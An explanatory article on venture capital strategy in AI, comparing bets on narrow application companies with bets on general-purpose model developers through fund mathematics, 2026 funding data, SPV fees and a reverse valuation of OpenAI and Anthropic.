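# Venture investment in narrow AI applications versus general-purpose AI developers

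## The two strategies and where the money goes

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young private companies in return for part-ownership. These funds can back two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) company, and some back both. A handful of firms, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, build general-purpose AI models and raise tens of billions of dollars to do it. Several thousand others sell AI for a particular kind of work, such as reviewing contracts, writing software or finding drugs, and most of them raise a tiny fraction of that amount.

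A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. A model developer is a company whose main business is building foundation models. It sells subscriptions to its own assistants and agents, and it sells other companies metered access to its models for use in their software, usually charging per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). An application company sells AI for particular work, usually built on someone else's models.

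In an invented example, a law firm pays a legal AI company $1,000 a month so that one lawyer can use its contract-review program. When the lawyer uploads a contract, the program sends the text to a foundation model, along with the legal AI company's instructions and some relevant precedents. The program then checks the answer and lays it out as a marked-up draft. The model's developer bills the legal AI company $300 for the month's tokens. This is the legal AI company's inference cost, the cost of running a model each time someone uses it. The developer runs the model on chips rented from a cloud provider for perhaps $150. If the legal AI company has no other direct costs, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 70%. The developer's is 50%, and out of that it still has to pay for training the next model.

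The chain can be shorter. The legal AI company could pay the developer nothing by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under its licence. Or the law firm could skip the legal AI company and subscribe to the developer's own assistant. The cloud provider at the far end may also own part of the developer. In Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026, Google led a $10 billion portion and Amazon a $5 billion one, according to *资本即产能* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

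### Two kinds of narrow company

"Narrow" covers businesses with very different costs. 李 (2026), in *2026，AI应用的钱都流向了哪里？*, describes two Chinese companies that both sell AI tools for making images and video. The parent of LiblibAI combines other firms' models and focuses on creative tools and workflow. In May 2026 it reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $300 million, an unaudited figure equal to about $25 million a month. The company behind PixVerse trains its own video models. Its run-rate revenue had passed $40 million by October 2025, and it raised $300 million in March 2026, partly to train more models. By its own account, its products roughly pay for themselves before the cost of training, which is a large expense. The two revenue figures are seven months apart, so they don't compare well, but the companies' continuing costs do differ.

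PixVerse runs on a specialised model, meaning here one that a company has trained, or trained further, for one field or task. Some companies also own whatever their model helps to produce. A drug discovery company that keeps the rights to a molecule would not lose its patent if a cheaper general model appeared. But it earns its money from the drug, years later and only if the trials succeed, which makes it closer to a biotechnology investment than a software one.

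Companies also move between the categories. PixVerse's maker is now spending on "world models", which simulate whole environments and could have many uses besides making video clips. Other companies change category when their owner changes. *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) lists two examples among the year's defining deals: SpaceX's $250 billion merger with xAI, a model developer, and its announced $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Any count of "application companies" therefore depends on how the person counting classifies cases like these.

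### How a venture fund works

A venture fund gets its money from limited partners, such as pension funds and endowments, who commit a sum and let the fund's managers choose the companies. The managers buy stakes over the first few years and try to turn them back into cash within about ten. They typically charge a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and keep around 20% of the profit. On a $100 million fund, the fees can reach $20 million over its life, which leaves $80 million to invest. If the managers sell everything for $300 million, the gross multiple (the value of an investment divided by the money put in, before fees and profit share) is 3.75. The limited partners get back $260 million, or 2.6 times the $100 million they committed.

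Each funding round sets a price for the company. In May 2026, Anthropic's investors valued it at $900 billion before they put in $65 billion. Its post-money valuation, which includes the new money, was therefore $965 billion. The new shares made up about 6.7% of the company, so an investor who had owned 1% owned about 0.93% afterwards. This fall in an investor's percentage stake when a company issues new shares is called dilution. A company that raises many rounds will dilute its early backers many times.

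Headline valuations may be misleading. Stanford and colleagues point out that investors had committed $15 billion of that $65 billion earlier, and that a post-money valuation usually reflects the highest price in the round, which not all investors paid.

A fund gets cash only at an exit, when the company lists on a stock exchange, another company buys it, or the fund sells its shares privately to another investor. A few exits bring in most of the money, a pattern venture investors call the power law. According to The Information, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, warned in February 2025 that most AI investments would lose money, but he expected some companies to grow large enough to make up for the failures.

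### What each side believes

Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in the *Venture Monitor*, sees venture firms splitting into two business models. Some make very large, long-term investments in a few frontier AI companies, an approach she likens to private infrastructure finance. Others follow the traditional model of spreading smaller sums over many early-stage companies.

The case for investing in applications starts with the fact that someone else has already paid for the model, so an application company can get a product to customers with little capital and a fund can buy in cheaply. According to PitchBook, the median American AI company raising a Series A (usually the first large round after seed funding) in the first half of 2026 was valued at $83 million before the new money. At about that price, $10 million buys roughly a tenth of the company, compared with about a thousandth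 of one per cent of Anthropic in its May round.

An application company can also switch suppliers when a rival's model becomes better or cheaper, so it benefits from competition among developers. *Vertical AI Companies* (2026), a guide for founders by the venture firm CRV, makes this case and argues that customers' data, a place in their daily routine and compliance with their industry's rules will outlast any particular model. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning things besides the technology itself that a company needs in order to profit from it, such as licences or laboratories. CRV invests in companies of this kind and wants to attract their founders, so it has an interest in presenting them favourably. Its best-known example, the legal AI company Harvey, has more than 1,000 customers.

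Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures told the *Venture Monitor* that a billion-dollar outcome can be transformational for a firm the size of his. Equal Ventures makes early investments in fields such as insurance and energy, and it does not need a stake in a trillion-dollar company.

Investors who prefer developers are attracted by the high cost of building models, because very few rivals can afford it. PitchBook's analysts chose foundation models as their favourite AI investment in December 2025. In *2026 Artificial Intelligence Outlook*, Wright, Javaheri and colleagues (2025) credit developers with "clearer business durability than most application-layer startups" and expect customers to sign long commitments and run more work through the models each year. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of corporate buyers, puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion for 2026, more than four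 times the year before. A developer can also enter any application market, since it already has the model. Its shareholders gain even when another company sells a successful legal or coding product, provided that company pays the developer for tokens.

Dan-the-stock-picker skills count for less in this second strategy.

A fund needs a way into the round. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* describes managers telling their limited partners that the job is now "access", no longer "picking". The same article warns that good open-weight models could reduce the lead that justified the price.

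Menlo Ventures invests in both general-purpose AI developers and narrow applications. On its website, the firm congratulates Anthropic, as a partner, on its stock-market listing, and also advertises investments in fields from cybersecurity to healthcare. Readers of its market survey should keep the Anthropic stake in mind.

### Can anyone still start a developer?

Aaref Hilaly, a partner at Bain Capital Ventures, doubted that investors would pay for one more foundation model developer if it took "the same approach" as the few already in business. "I don't think it's fundable today," he told an audience at The Information's AI Summit in San Francisco. The write-up by The Information's partnerships team is undated, but the publication's archive puts the summit on 5 September 2024, so he almost certainly said this then. At the same event Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI, called a cluster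 of 100,000 Nvidia chips "table stakes", an entry cost that made Hilaly's doubt reasonable.

Investors have since funded several new developers. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to PitchBook's *Emerging Tech Indicator*. Jeff Bezos's Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026), and Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the following quarter. These three rounds total $19 billion, so the remark is wrong if it is meant to cover every new developer.

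Hilaly specified "the same approach", however, and neither Prometheus nor Safe Superintelligence was copying OpenAI. Prometheus set out to build AI for engineering and manufacturing, and Safe Superintelligence planned to reach superintelligence before selling anything. Reflection, with its general open-weight models, came closer, and by October 2026 PitchBook's *The Daily Pitch* (2026) had relayed a report that Nvidia was in talks to buy it. In China, 吴 (2026), in *上半年，VC们的钱一半投向了AI，光这30家公司就融了超1700亿元*, concludes much as Hilaly does that it is too late to found a pure general-model company. Yet DeepSeek, an established developer, had just raised 51 billion yuan in its first funding round. Investors still fund developers, but they seem much less willing to fund a late copy of an existing one.

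### The count for 2026

PitchBook, Crunchbase and KPMG publish the most quoted totals for venture investment, but their figures differ. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion worldwide and KPMG counted $170.9 billion. A share calculated from one firm's deals and another firm's total can be badly wrong.

AI companies received $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion invested in the United States in the first half of 2026, or 86%, according to PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). They made up only 43% of the deals. AI's share of the money was 10% a decade earlier, according to NVCA (2026), and 65% in 2025. This year's share has fallen slightly since the summer, to 82.7% for the first nine months, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Worldwide, Crunchbase put AI's share at 64% in the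 third quarter, as reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in three rounds in the first half of the year. The first-quarter edition of KPMG's *Venture Pulse* lists $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic, and Anthropic raised the rest in May. Together, the rounds equal about 43% of the $510 billion that Crunchbase counted worldwide, a total reported in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom* (Riley, 2026). They also equal about 53% of PitchBook's total for American venture investment and 61% of its total for American AI investment. Axios, citing PitchBook, reports that the two companies received over 60% of all American venture money, but that figure probably covers only AI investment.

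Application companies account for most AI deals but receive a minority of the money. According to PitchBook's worldwide figures for 2025, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), "sector-specific applications" had 4,644 deals worth $94 billion, about 64% of AI deals and 39% of their value. "Horizontal platforms", which include automation software and computer vision as well as model developers, had 1,829 deals worth $109 billion. A few large rounds can shift the split. In the twelve months to March 2026, horizontal platforms took $299 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*, and $172 billion of that came from the first-quarter rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

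A smaller sample, cited by 虎嗅网, covers the market after those giant rounds. It includes 413 deals that 25 venture firms joined in the third quarter of 2026. Seven deals for model companies were worth $4.88 billion, an average of nearly $700 million each. Seventy-three deals for business applications were worth $5.18 billion, but Cognition, Harvey and Lovable raised 57% of that, and the other seventy deals averaged about $32 million. These amounts are for whole rounds, including money from investors outside the 25 firms.

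That last caveat applies even more to the developers' totals. Much of the "venture" money in them comes from companies that sell chips and computing to AI firms. Nvidia alone put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the first four months of 2026, including $30 billion for OpenAI, according to 虎嗅网. A chip maker can earn back part of such an investment through its own sales, which a pension fund's venture manager cannot do.

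## How entry price and fund size decide which bets can pay

An investor's gross multiple on one company depends on what the company is worth at the exit, what it cost when the investor bought in, and how much of the stake later funding rounds dilute away:

gross multiple = (exit value ÷ post-money valuation at entry) × share of the stake kept after dilution

If a $300 million fund invests $15 million in one company, it needs a gross multiple of 20 for that investment alone to return the whole fund. At a post-money valuation of $100 million, $15 million buys 15% of an application company. If later rounds halve that stake to 7.5%, the company has to sell or list for $4 billion for the stake to be worth $300 million. The table repeats the calculation for a general-purpose developer at two valuations at which investors have bought into Anthropic, about $4.1 billion in 2023 and the $965 billion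 that Anthropic (2026) announced in May.

| Entry price (post-money) | Stake that $15 million buys | Share of stake kept | Exit needed for a multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company, $100 million | 15% | half | $4 billion |
| Developer, $4.1 billion | 0.37% | half | $164 billion |
| Developer, $965 billion | 0.0016% | all | $19.3 trillion |

The last figure is more than half the yearly output of the American economy, even without dilution. The second and third rows both describe Anthropic, which was a model developer at both dates, so only the price differs. At a value of $965 billion, a $15 million stake bought in 2023 and later diluted by half would be worth about $1.8 billion on paper, six times the size of the fund.

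Entry price can matter more than whether a company develops general-purpose models or narrow applications. Cohere, a model developer, raised $5 million in its first round, according to Pipeline Road (2026). Legora, which sells legal AI, raised $11 million. Investors now value both above $5 billion. Pipeline Road also estimates that OpenAI's first-round investors would make 30 to 40 times their money at projected listing prices, compared with more than 300 times for Google's early backers. CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) lists only three things an early-stage investor controls: entry valuation, avoiding losses, and finding big winners more often.

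### Why a few investments make most of the return

Managers look for multiples as high as 20 because most of their other investments will lose money. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) studied American startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the total gross return. The paper had to assume many missing exit values, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

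David Clark of VenCap, a British firm that invests in venture funds, described a newer dataset on The Limited Partner podcast's *What Every LP Gets Wrong About Power Laws* (2023). It covers more than 11,000 companies backed by 259 early-stage funds that started between 1986 and 2018. Over half of the companies failed to return the money invested, and about 1.1% each earned back an entire fund. That is roughly 120 companies, so most funds can't have had one. Of the funds that tripled their investors' money after fees, 90% had at least one. VenCap chose to invest in these funds, so they are probably better than average.

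The mathematics of such a distribution is awkward. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) approximates venture returns with a power law, in which the chance of getting back at least *x* times the investment is (*x* ÷ 0.35)^−1.05. This gives a 33% chance of recovering the money and a 3% chance of making ten times or more. The average depends on how large the largest winner can be. If nothing returns more than 1,000 times its cost, the average multiple is about 2.4. With a ceiling of 50 it falls to 1.6, and with a ceiling of 10 to just under 1.2. (The curve fits the small returns badly, since most failures return nothing, so these averages are only rough.)

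A high entry price limits how many times over an investment can pay back. A company valued at $100 million can in principle become 1,000 times more valuable, but one valued at $965 billion can't, so its new investors have to make up for the lack of giant returns by losing money less often.

Two studies suggest that venture investors have trouble identifying winners in advance. At one successful venture firm, Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores partners gave companies when they first invested and the eventual returns. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared the portfolios of thousands of investors with random picks from the same years, regions and industries. The real portfolios were no more likely to contain very high multiples. But the study had no valuations, so it calculated multiples by dividing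 the size of a company's next round by the size of its current one. That ratio is a poor guide to what investors eventually get back, especially from the biggest winners.

Clark disagrees that it is all chance. VenCap puts most of its money with about a dozen managers, and around half of their funds finish in the top quarter. Choosing managers is his business, so he has an interest in saying this. One manager told him that most good firms recognise the best deals and that the hard part is winning them. The manager does this by having a successful founder from an earlier investment vouch for him, a skill that has more to do with getting into deals than with predicting which companies will succeed.

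### Twenty application bets against one developer bet

Ignoring fees, the $300 million fund could make twenty investments of $15 million each in application companies, or put all its money into one general-purpose AI developer.

*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) gives odds that we can use for the application companies. It reports a study by the venture firm Correlation Ventures of more than 21,000 financings, of which 65% returned less than they cost, 25% returned one to five times the money, 6% five to ten times, and 4% ten times or more. If we assume average multiples of 0.2, 2, 7 and 20 for these four groups, the expected multiple is 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.06 × 7 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.85.

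No comparable record exists for developers at today's prices, so these odds are invented. This example assumes the developer has a 25% chance of returning 0.2 times the money, a 50% chance of 1.6 times and a 25% chance of 4 times. The expected multiple is also 1.85, which makes the difference in risk easier to see.

| | Expected multiple | Chance of losing more than half the fund | Chance of any loss | Chance of at least quadrupling the fund |
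|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty application bets | 1.85 | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| One developer bet | 1.85 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The chance of some loss is nearly the same either way. The chance of a disastrous loss is about twelve times higher with the developer, but so is the chance of a spectacular success. A pension fund that holds stakes in thirty venture funds might reasonably accept this risk in one of them. The venture fund's managers have more reason to worry, because they need a decent result to raise their next fund. In any case, fund agreements usually cap the share that can go into a single company.

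Even with twenty bets, a fund has a 44% chance of holding none of the 20-times winners, and funds that miss them average a multiple of only 1.1. The results are also sensitive to the assumptions. If winners of that size make up 1% of application companies instead of 4%, and the other 3% return 7 times their cost, the expected multiple drops to 1.46 and the developer bet looks better. The calculation also treats the twenty companies as independent, but many of them buy from the same few suppliers and could suffer together. Adding a 10% chance of a shock that cuts all twenty to 0.2 times their cost raises the chance of losing more than half the fund from 2% to about 12%.

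Investors disagree about how many bets to make. The investor Peter Thiel has recommended holding only "seven or eight companies", each able to return the whole fund. AngelList analysed 1,808 startup investments on its platform and concluded that investors should make more bets. On the odds above, eight bets give a 28% chance of at least one 20-times winner, twenty give 56% and forty give 80%. But forty bets from a $300 million fund are $7.5 million each, so a 20-times winner returns only half the fund.

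### Why large funds struggle with small rounds

A $10 billion fund could make the same $15 million investment in the same application company. If the company reached $4 billion, the fund would receive $300 million, which is 3% of its size. The company would have to reach about $133 billion for that investment to return the full $10 billion. Investing the whole fund in $15 million amounts would take 667 companies, far more than its partners could advise. They also couldn't invest $500 million in this company, because that is five times what the whole company is worth.

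Some large investors think such outcomes will become more common. In *Why $1B Exits are Dead* (George and Clark, 2026), David George of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz discusses with VenCap's Clark why AI companies may end up much larger than most investors expect. If AI companies do grow that large, early application rounds become more useful to big funds. George's firm manages very large funds, so it benefits if limited partners expect this growth. A large fund can also wait to invest until an application company is raising hundreds of millions, but it then pays a much higher entry price.

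About 89% of the funds in Carta's *VC Fund Performance* are under $100 million, but funds of at least that size took about 57% of the cash raised in 2025. *The VC Convergence Era* (Huang, 2026) reports that even Benchmark, which had kept its funds to around $500 million for nearly two decades, closed two funds totalling $2 billion in June 2026. The larger fund, at roughly $1.3 billion, was the firm's first for later-stage companies.

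It is unclear whether small funds outperform large ones. Carta's *In recent vintages, $1M-$10M VC funds tend to outperform $100M+ funds* finds that the smallest funds tend to do better. Clark argues in *Is Venture Capital Entirely Based on Luck?* that many datasets overstate small funds' performance because failed funds don't report their results, though he says Carta's may be free of this bias. He thinks small funds are overrepresented among both the best and the worst performers, as one would expect if one successful investment can transform a small fund's returns.

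### Access and special-purpose vehicles

Small funds have the opposite problem with developers, whose rounds can be too large for them to keep up with. Ten companies took 30% of the $320 billion invested in American startups in 2025, according to NVCA. That is about $96 billion, more than the $67 billion that all American venture funds raised that year. Early backers often have the right to keep their percentage by buying into later rounds, but they need the cash to use it. An investor with 1% of Anthropic would have needed $650 million to keep that percentage in the May round, more than twice the size of a $300 million fund.

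New investors have to persuade the company to let them in. *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in late April, Anthropic gave would-be investors 48 hours to submit the amount they wanted to invest. One market insider guessed that investors wanted to put as much as $1 trillion into $30 billion to $50 billion of shares. This guess is surely too rough to rely on, since nobody tracks the whole market, but the company clearly had little need for a $15 million cheque from an unknown fund.

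Buying from an existing shareholder is difficult too. Most startups require board approval before anyone sells common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), and restrictions on preferred stock, which venture investors usually hold, become more common once a company is worth over $10 billion.

A manager who has secured a place in a round but can't fill it from the main fund can raise the rest from limited partners or outsiders through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a fund created for one investment. Thrive Capital led a purchase of existing OpenAI shares and set up an SPV alongside it, worth under $10 million, for limited partners who wanted a larger stake, according to Mascarenhas in *How Investors Are Using SPVs to Buy Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The main fund stays diversified, and only the people who opted in take the extra risk. The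 manager can also earn fees on the additional money.

Those fees vary widely. Morgan Stanley charged wealthy clients a flat 1% for access to Anthropic's February 2026 round, according to Delfineo's *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley charged sharply different fees* (2026). Goldman Sachs charged 1.25% a year plus 17.5% of profits above an 8% return. Garfinkle's insider had seen SPVs that invested through several other SPVs, with combined charges of 20% upfront, 2% a year and more than 30% of the profit.

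If a client invests $100,000, the vehicle deducts five years of fixed fees upfront, and the shares then double over those five years, the client ends up with $198,000 on Morgan Stanley's terms. On Goldman's terms, the client ends up with about $180,000 if the 8% is a yearly threshold. With the stacked SPVs, the client ends up with about $128,000, a gain of 28%.

The client may not own anything, either. Anthropic (2026) states that it does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock and that any transfer without its board's approval is void. The ban seems less absolute in practice, because the banks brought clients into the February round and Garfinkle calls it common knowledge that SPVs are among Anthropic's shareholders. An outsider offered a stake through two or three intermediaries cannot easily tell an approved vehicle from a worthless one.

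### Do late investors give up return for safety?

People who buy into developers late can argue that they are aiming for less than 20 times their money. A company with billions in revenue is less likely to fail than a new one, and it may be close to a stock-market listing. A smaller multiple can also produce a higher yearly return if it comes sooner. Doubling the money in two years is a gain of 41% a year, while making 20 times the money in ten years is 35% a year. Late investors' preferred shares also often give them the right to recover their money before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold for a low price.

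Past data support the claim about risk. Stanfill (2021), in *VC Returns by Series*, examined exits between 2009 and August 2021. About 24% of companies that had raised a Series A failed, compared with 12% of those that had reached a Series F, typically the sixth large round. Measured by money instead of companies, the failure rate fell from 16% to 4.5%. Returns also fell, from 26.7% a year at Series A to between 15.2% and 19.4% in the five later rounds. Stanfill warns that the data probably miss many failures, particularly early ones, so the true return advantage of Series A is likely to be smaller.

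Late investors have done better since then. American venture funds returned 21.1% in 2025, and later-stage strategies did best, according to Cambridge Associates' *US PE/VC Benchmark Commentary*. Based on the prices listed in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*, someone who invested in Anthropic in March 2025, when it was already worth $61.5 billion, had about 12.5 times their money on paper by May 2026, after dilution in the three rounds between. But for investors who bought in May 2026 to do as well, Anthropic would have to be worth about $12 trillion. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) had already described the exits needed by investors in AI companies' Series D and later rounds as "exceptionally large".

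Investors get their cash back quickly only if the company lists. The median startup worth over $1 billion that reached an exit in 2025 had taken 9.2 years to do so, up from 6.1 in 2016, according to Huang. MSCI's *Private markets holding onto assets for longer* (2026) found that the average age of the investments venture funds still hold had risen from about two years in 2000 to almost six by late 2025. A "late" round can therefore come years before an exit. Anthropic's May investors had more reason than most to expect a quick exit, since Garfinkle reported at the time that the company was widely expected to list within the year.

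The safety argument is weaker for a single developer than for late-stage investing in general. Stanfill's failure rates are averages across many companies, most of them far smaller. An investor can back fifty late-stage software companies and expect a failure rate near the average, but there are only a handful of leading developers, and a slump in demand for AI would hurt all of them at once. Late rounds in successful application companies also trade return for safety, and investors can spread their money across more of them.

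An investment that returns a low multiple also has to be big to matter to the fund. If the $300 million fund puts $15 million into a developer and doubles it, the profit is 5% of the fund, however quickly it arrives. To return the whole fund by doubling, the managers would have to put $150 million into that one company.

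## What a model developer must earn to justify its price

The cash a business produces must eventually justify a price like $965 billion, whatever multiple an investor hopes for. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) starts from the prices investors agreed for OpenAI in March 2026 ($852 billion) and Anthropic in May ($965 billion), and estimates the yearly revenue each company would need ten years later to justify its price.

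### From a price to a revenue figure

The calculation values a company by its free cash flow, the part of revenue left after operating costs, taxes, capital spending and the cash needed for day-to-day business. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so each year's cash is divided by a growing factor based on the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. At a rate of 15%, $115 next year is worth $100 now. With a ten-year horizon, the equation is:

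λP = Σ [Rₜ × mₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ] + q × R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)¹⁰]

The left side is the value the business has to justify. On the right, Σ adds up the discounted cash from years t = 1 to 10, and the last term is today's value of all the cash after that. Revenue (Rₜ) grows by the same percentage every year, and the cash margin (mₜ) rises in equal steps.

| Symbol | Meaning | Main case | Where it comes from |
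|---|---|---|---|
| P | Post-money valuation | $852 billion (OpenAI), $965 billion (Anthropic) | Company announcements |
| R₀ | Yearly revenue pace at the start | $24 billion, $47 billion | Company announcements |
| R₁₀ | Revenue in year ten | Unknown | The equation's answer |
| λ | Share of the valuation that operations must justify | 1 | Assumption |
| m₀, m₁₀ | Free cash flow as a share of revenue, at the start and in year ten | −10%, 25% | Assumption |
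| r | Discount rate | 15% | Assumption |
| g | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% | Assumption |
| q | Share of the value after year ten that counts | 1 | Assumption |

Only the first two rows are observed, and the revenue figures are unaudited run rates. Anthropic said only that its run rate was "above" $47 billion.

To justify its price, OpenAI must grow by 49% a year for ten years, until it earns $1.32 trillion a year.

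| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 billion | −6.5% | −$2.3 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 3 | $80 billion | 0.5% | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 5 | $178 billion | 7.5% | $13 billion | $7 billion |
| 8 | $593 billion | 18% | $107 billion | $35 billion |
| 10 | $1,321 billion | 25% | $330 billion | $82 billion |
| All later years | grows 2% a year | 25% | | $641 billion |

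The first five years account for only about $6 billion of the $852 billion. About three quarters of the value comes after year ten, so an investor at this price is betting mostly on what OpenAI will earn after 2036. Anthropic's result is similar, with $1.47 trillion in year ten, growth of 41% a year, and 74% of the value coming after year ten.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

| Assumptions | OpenAI, year ten | Anthropic, year ten |
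|---|---|---|
| 15% discount rate, 25% margin | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 15% discount rate, 40% margin | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% discount rate, 25% margin | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% discount rate, 40% margin | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| As in the first row, but counting half the value after year ten | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |

The discount rate matters most. A venture fund has reason to ask for at least 15% a year, which is close to the lowest return that Stanfill found for late venture rounds. Shareholders in large listed companies often accept less, so 10% may be a better rate for them.

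The 40% margin is harder to defend. Peterson compares it with two mature companies. ServiceNow, which sells business software, turned 34.5% of its revenue into cash in fiscal 2025, or 19.7% after subtracting the value of the shares it paid to staff. Accenture, a consulting firm, turned 15.6% into cash. To reach 40%, a developer would have to beat both while paying to train new models.

Prices under discussion in the autumn of 2026 valued OpenAI at $1.43 trillion and Anthropic at $2 trillion. At those valuations, the combined revenue the two companies would need in year ten rises from $2.79 trillion to $5.37 trillion in the main case, and from $733 billion to $1.41 trillion in the most favourable one. Anthropic ended its first week on the stock market in November worth $1.6 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). At that price,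 by the same equation, Anthropic alone would need about $2.5 trillion, or about $650 billion on the favourable assumptions.

Rapid growth since the spring barely changes these targets. Doubling the starting revenue lowers the year-ten requirement by only 2–3%, although it makes the target easier to reach.

### How much of the market would that take?

Peterson next supposes a total for customers' worldwide spending on AI software and services in 2036, including completed work. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is that total times the fraction that reaches model developers, times the two companies' fraction of what developers receive. The table shows the product of the two fractions.

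| Customer spending in 2036 | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

A share of 139.5% is impossible. The other figures depend on how much of the customer's money reaches the developer. The law firm in the earlier example paid $1,000 for its contract-review program, and the developer received $300 of that. If 30% of a $5 trillion market reached developers, they would collect $1.5 trillion. That is too little for the main case, and even in the favourable case OpenAI and Anthropic would need almost half of it. A developer that sells directly to the customer keeps the whole payment but also bears more of the cost of delivering the work.

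The three market sizes are hypothetical. For scale, Peterson cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI software and services will total $1.04 trillion in 2026, though that figure may count some transactions twice. Growing from there to $5 trillion in about ten years would require growth of 17% a year, and reaching $10 trillion in the same period would require 25%.

Subscriptions could supply only a small part of the revenue. In February 2026, over 50 million people subscribed to OpenAI's consumer plans, and businesses paid for another 9 million users. Peterson supposes 200 million consumer subscribers and 100 million business users, who would bring in $52.8 billion a year at his benchmark prices. Metered use of the models would have to supply the other $1.27 trillion in the main case, or about $295 billion in the favourable one.

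### What the calculation leaves out

A reverse valuation shows what would have to be true for a price to make sense. It doesn't measure how likely that is, and it can't show what the investors expected.

The price is also a rough target. Investors' preferred shares carry extra protections, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares probably overstates the company's value. Part of the price also pays for the company's cash and short-term investments, which Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts at $122 billion after the May round. Subtracting that from the $965 billion lowers the main-case requirement from $1.47 trillion to roughly $1.3 trillion.

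On the other hand, the equation may understate what a developer must earn, because it considers only one outcome and investors have to allow for failure. If a developer has a 50% chance of ending up worthless, its success has to be worth twice as much to justify the same price. A 15% discount rate may already include some allowance for this, but nobody can say how much.

PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Peterson's most favourable case requires roughly the same revenue, but not until year ten. In his main case, Anthropic would have revenue of about $260 billion in year five.

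Some investors may be counting on AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) calls this self-improvement Anthropic's core business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus. Such self-improvement could cut the cost of building and running models and open new markets. But as Peterson points out, earnings would still depend on what customers pay and how hard rivals compete.

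### Anthropic's costs in 2026

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to check the margins. The second- and third-quarter figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
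| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$974 million | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$567 million | $1.72 |

A year earlier, Anthropic earned only 68 cents per dollar of computing. Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, slightly more than Peterson's main case requires in the first year. Anthropic also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

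Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. With share-based pay also excluded, its margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

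The net loss of $23.3 billion is much less informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. These notes turn into shares, so the liability grows on paper when the company's value rises, but no cash leaves the business.

Serving customers costs a model developer little compared with its other expenses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of the tokens Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That suggests a gross margin of around 85%, before the fees that cloud companies charge for selling its models. PitchBook had used computing data to estimate a margin of about 44% for the second quarter, so the two figures almost certainly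 count different costs. Anthropic's whole computing bill for the half-year was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the rest presumably went on research and training, which a developer must keep funding to stay ahead.

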